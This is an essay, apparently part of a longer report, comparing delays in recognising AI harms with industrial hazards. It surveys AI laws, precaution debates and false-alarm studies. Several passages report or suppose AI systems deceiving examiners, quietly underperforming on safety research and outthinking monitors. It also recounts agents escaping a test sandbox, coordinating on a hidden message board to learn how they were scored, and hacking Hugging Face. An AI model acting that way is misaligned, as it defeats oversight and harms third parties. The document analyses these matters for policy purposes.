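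The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that AI's effects are unforeseeable. It recommends that policymakers react nimbly instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction", and says that resilience also matters for diffuse harms. This is sensible, since nobody can list in advance every value that an AI's objective omits.

Resilience helps with some harms more than others. A hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack within days, but it is much harder to say what, other than reducing the lead in the air, would have made children resilient to leaded gasoline. For slow harms, the useful part of the proposal is monitoring, which still requires knowing what to measure.

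### Where AI should be easier to correct

An AI developer can reverse a mistake more easily than any manufacturer of the older hazards could. It can restore an earlier version of its software within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but nobody can recall the CFCs already in the air. It also needs no new law to change an objective, and its customers don't have to replace any equipment.

This advantage applies only while the developer controls the system. Once the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone who has downloaded them can keep using and sharing the faulty version. A rollback also doesn't undo what the system has already done, such as moving money or giving advice that somebody has followed.

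People may also come to depend on a system too much to withdraw it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano described a future in which AI systems are collectively much more powerful than people. He said that by then "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes", because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would oppose it. He put "people" in quotation marks, apparently to include AI systems. This has not happened so far, though users' protests did lead OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o.

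AI developers can also keep better records than were available to the doctors who studied asbestos, who had to reconstruct where patients had worked or lived decades earlier. Developers can log every exchange and compare users' behavior before and after a change. They can also give different versions of a system to randomly chosen groups, whereas randomly exposing people to lead would have been unethical. But conversation logs do not record what happens to a user over the following year, and investigators still have to think of a harm before searching for it.

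AI can help with the search because it can read far more transcripts than any team of people. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Neither method can make a slow harm appear sooner. If chatbots affect how children learn to handle disagreement, the full effect will take years to emerge, and until then researchers will have to rely on ambiguous early signs. Christiano also warns that the systems that automated monitors watch may learn to outthink them.

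Commercial incentives will correct some faults without outside pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect badly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth buying. That is plausible for a coding assistant that deletes files, because the customer suffers directly. It is less plausible for a chatbot that flatters its users, since many of them enjoy the flattery, or for a system that harms people who never bought it.

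### Where AI may be harder to correct

AI developers hold most of the evidence about their systems, including the training data, the logs and many of the test results. Among the industrial cases, recognition of harm was slowest where manufacturers held nearly all the evidence, as with leaded gasoline and PFOA. Outsiders are somewhat better placed with AI, because anyone can question a public chatbot and publish the answers. Such tests show how a model behaves when questioned, but only the company can see how hundreds of millions of people use it.

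In the older cases, companies hid the evidence, but investigators could eventually obtain their files or question their staff. Unlike a chemical, an AI system might change its behavior when a scientist examines it. If the system also does part of the safety research, a fault in it can weaken the search for that fault, because the system might do worse work without saying so.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that safety evaluations already test for it. They expect better AI to improve both the ability to deceive and the ability to detect deception. It is unclear which will improve faster, and this could change from one generation of models to the next.

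Christiano suggests that if people are good at catching minor failures, they may see no medium-sized failures before a very large one. Visible disasters such as Yusho and the Antarctic ozone hole often prompted governments to act in the past, so catching minor failures could leave governments without that prompt until a very large failure occurs. Small faults should still be fixed, but a long run of quick repairs is weak evidence that the next fault will be small.

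Slow harms are also difficult to study because developers replace models quickly. If researchers follow a chatbot's users for two years and find that their mental health has worsened, the developer has probably replaced the model by the time the study appears and can say that the results no longer apply. Asbestos makers could say the same of their factories, but conditions there changed over decades, while a chatbot may change several times during a single study. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying features that successive models share, such as training on users' approval, but only if developers disclose how they trained each version.

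## Ways to shorten the delay, and the costs of acting early

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have tried six main ways of catching harm sooner, and each now has a counterpart in AI law. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these methods in fields such as medicines and factory pollution, but nobody has yet done so for AI, where the oldest of the laws below has applied for less than two years. Any of the six can also restrict something that turns out to be safe, and people disagree about how often that happens.

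### AI rules in December 2026

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), so the binding American statutes come from the states.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
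| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Checks by independent organizations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for harm to third parties |
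| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Rules for high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) report that all three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. That is a change from July, when the sponsors of the first FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

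Hashim and his co-authors consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the pace of change doubled every year, by then AI would be changing the world almost three times as fast as when the bill passed. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

### Testing before release

Since 1962, when Congress reacted to thalidomide, American drug companies have had to prove that new medicines are effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients, with little gain in quality. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law caused, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

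The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 set a much weaker test for industrial chemicals. It let about 62,000 of them stay on the market without new studies, and three decades later the EPA had ordered tests on fewer than 200. Even a thorough testing program finds only the problems that people think to look for. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o missed the model's flattery because they did not include a check for it.

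SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model. The MONITOR Act would. Hashim and his co-authors say this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring officials to test models before companies use them internally. Unreleased models can also do harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in July 2026.

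### Independent access to evidence

The chemical histories suggest that independent measurement speeds up recognition, and there is also experimental evidence on how to make outside checks honest.

Factories in Gujarat, India, had to have their pollution audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 factories. For a random half, the organizers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their emissions.

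The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The White House's SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors also have a harder job than auditors who check smokestack emissions against a legal limit, because model safety has no agreed unit of measurement.

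### Mandatory incident reports

American chemical companies have had to report evidence of substantial risk to the EPA since 1977, but many did not. In 1991 the agency offered to cap fines for companies that handed over studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000. DuPont's concealment of its PFOA results came to light only through a farmer's lawsuit.

Reports seem to work better when the public can read them. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined a rule that made larger water suppliers in Massachusetts mail customers an annual account of any violations. Those suppliers cut their violations by 30 to 44 percent.

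Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous summaries. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, and it keeps details of security flaws from attackers. But it also removes the public pressure that probably changed behavior in Massachusetts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

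In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models, about 700 of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
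|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI sees models escaping their isolated test environment and lets the evaluation continue |
| July | The agents break into Hugging Face, which reports an intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the evaluator METR publish reports |
| 30 September | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| 16 November | California sues |

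Constantin (2026) gives the May date in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Sabin (2026) also reports several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group investigated how the agents had cooperated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board. The investigators thought the agents mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI scored the test, whereas Hugging Face concluded that they wanted the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the message board came back after a wipe.

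OpenAI's public admission came about eight weeks after the first warning, and the lawsuit followed within six months, whereas the industrial cases usually took decades to produce a first rule. But the harm also came much faster. The attack was over in about 60 hours, so a company could meet even New York's 72-hour deadline after the damage was done.

An early report of the escapes in May would have been more useful, because it might have prompted someone to stop the evaluation. SB 53 may not have required such a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. European law may also have had a gap, since Constantin reports that the AI Act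 might not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

California sued OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. The state also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

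OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on these claims. The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the violations.

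### Monitoring after release

Monitoring has changed at least one major decision about chemicals. In 1982 the EPA was considering looser limits on lead in gasoline. Blood samples from a national health survey then showed that children's lead levels had been falling along with the lead in fuel, and the agency tightened the limits instead.

The evidence from medicine is less certain. After thalidomide, many countries set up systems to collect reports of side effects. Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs launched after 1960 were withdrawn more quickly, but some of that improvement is only apparent, because their records ended in 2014 and a drug launched in 2000 could not show a twenty-year delay.

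The European Environment Agency listed long-term monitoring second among its twelve lessons from past hazards. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to keep monitoring their systems after sale, but this duty will apply only when the rest of the high-risk rules do. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, so it does not require developers to check whether chatbots are slowly changing users' mental health. Since the break-in, OpenAI has promised to monitor its own tests more. This may catch escaping agents, but it will not help with slow harms.

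### Rules that tighten by a set procedure

The main precedent from chemical regulation is the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure, which let governments tighten CFC limits without a new treaty. No one has separated the procedure's effect from that of the treaty's other features.

The EU AI Act shows how a timetable can slip when it depends on technical work. European standards bodies were supposed to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. Lawmakers meanwhile postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The law will take full effect seven years after the Commission proposed it, about as long as the European Union typically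 takes to restrict a chemical.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the law overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems, and that the changes postponed the rules without fixing this problem. Someone who thinks the rules are sound can object to the same delay because it leaves people unprotected for longer.

Of the American proposals, only the SAFE AI Act would directly address how fast AI advances. It would let a federal AI standards center require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this would lower ε, the speed of change, while the other remedies mostly shorten δ, the time between corrections. However, capability growth is only a rough measure of how fast AI changes the world, and nobody has tried such a limit.

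### Shifting the burden of proof

Most twentieth-century chemical laws left the burden of proof with the regulator. The European proposal on PFAS would move it to manufacturers for that whole family of chemicals. In 2016 Congress made a smaller change, requiring the EPA to make a decision on new industrial chemicals before they go on sale. It is too early to judge the European proposal, and the 2016 change has had little systematic evaluation.

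Safety can be almost impossible to prove. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Strictly requiring proof of safety would therefore have kept nearly everything off the market. In practice, regulators choose a list of tests and accept passing them as sufficient evidence of safety.

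The same would be true of approval under the MONITOR Act. A developer cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so approval would depend largely on which tests the regulator chose and how soon it updated them. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would avoid some of this difficulty by making developers pay when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that no official has listed. But liability works poorly for slow harms, as asbestos victims found.

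### Precaution and Collingridge's dilemma

All of these remedies require someone to spend money or give up a benefit before the evidence is complete. The precautionary principle supports doing so, and it has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. The strong form, which a group of scientists and campaigners set out at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Most of the dispute is about this addition, and few critics object to the weak form.

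David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

CFCs fit this description well, since nobody suspected them until they had been in use for more than forty years. Leaded gasoline doesn't fit it, because the first warning came before the first sale, when switching to another additive would have cost little. OpenAI also had its warning while stopping the evaluation was still easy. Better forecasting would not fix such cases, because early knowledge exists but the people in charge don't act on it.

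Collingridge advised people to favor technologies and decisions that they could easily correct later, and to keep alternatives available, rather than try harder to predict a technology's effects. A developer following this advice who was unsure of a model would offer it through the developer's own servers, where it could be withdrawn, before publishing the weights.

### Trial and error, and the risks of precaution

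The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against precaution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover both the dangers and the benefits of a technology mainly by using it, and that a society that allows no trial without a guarantee against error will lose discoveries that make life safer. Nobody will be able to name the people those discoveries would have saved. He preferred to build up wealth, knowledge and the ability to recover, but he accepted prevention where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

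His argument is strong for errors that are small and show up quickly, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI learned from within days. His argument is weak for asbestos, because a trial started in 1955 would have produced results around 1990, and for PFAS, because the chemicals will stay in the environment whatever anyone learns.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating also creates risks. If every possible harm must be ruled out, the principle forbids a new product, a ban on it, and doing nothing. He thinks people miss this because they focus on one danger and overlook the others. He still favors special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

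Sodium nitrite, which is used to cure bacon, shows how regulators can deal with such a conflict. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, and no single substitute did everything they did. Hansen and Tickner recount that American officials rejected a ban and instead made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar substance, which keeps the cancer-causing compounds from forming. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of these compounds.

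A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the probability that a suspected hazard is real, H the harm an early restriction would prevent if the hazard is real, and C the cost of the restriction if it is not. Restricting early is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(C + H). If H is 20 times C, a probability of 5 percent is enough. If H equals C, the probability must be above 50 percent.

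Wildavsky would say that regulators underestimate C because they ignore lost discoveries. Supporters of precaution reply that H is very large when damage is permanent. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is valuable if the evidence will come soon and the harm builds up slowly.

### The search for false alarms

Past cases can partly show how often suspected hazards turn out to be harmless. While preparing its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Critics called this a gap, and the agency tried to fill it in the 2013 volume with a chapter by Hansen and Tickner, which builds on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

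They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had described as overregulation. Most came from a few books and websites by critics of regulation, including Wildavsky. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if officials had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. They gave priority to reviews by international bodies, then national ones, then individual studies.

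| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks include several hazards from earlier sections, such as PCBs, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from passive smoking. An accusation of overregulation is therefore weak evidence by itself that a hazard was overregulated.

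The most costly of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but officials feared they could not distribute it in time. About 40 million people received the vaccine. It appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in one of every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients, or 200 to 400 people in all. Officials stopped the program after about eleven weeks, and the pandemic never came. The vaccination campaign and the lawsuits that followed each cost around $100 million or more.

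The other three did less visible damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn against a blight that turned out to be mild. Congress ordered warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism later found not to apply to people. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and was slow to approve other irradiated foods, which scientific reviews have since found safe to eat.

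Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Tony Cox argues that their 2007 study labeled many uncertain risks as real, for instance by taking a statistical association as proof of cause or a regulator's deliberately cautious estimate as the true value. With such criteria, he writes, even a risk that does not exist can count as real. The study's list of cases gives him some support because it counts the flavoring MSG as a real risk, although controlled trials have mostly failed to reproduce the reactions people blame on it.

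Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check it. The 32 unsettled cases matter most. If research eventually showed all of them to be harmless, and officials had regulated every one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 percent of the total. That is an upper limit, since some of these alarms led to no regulation.

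The definition also excludes some of the harms that worry Wildavsky. British parents stopped vaccinating their children because of the MMR scare, but the case does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. If a company never develops a product because it fears regulation, there is no case to count either. The 88 cases are complaints rather than a sample of precautionary decisions, so even classifying them perfectly would not show what share of such decisions are mistaken.

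Hansen and Tickner suggest that officials can catch overregulation quickly, so its effects may not last as long as those of a missed hazard. That was true of swine flu, but correction took longer in the other cases. American regulators took 15 years after the bacon decision to allow irradiated spices. Congress renewed its saccharin law several times and did not drop the warning label until 2000.
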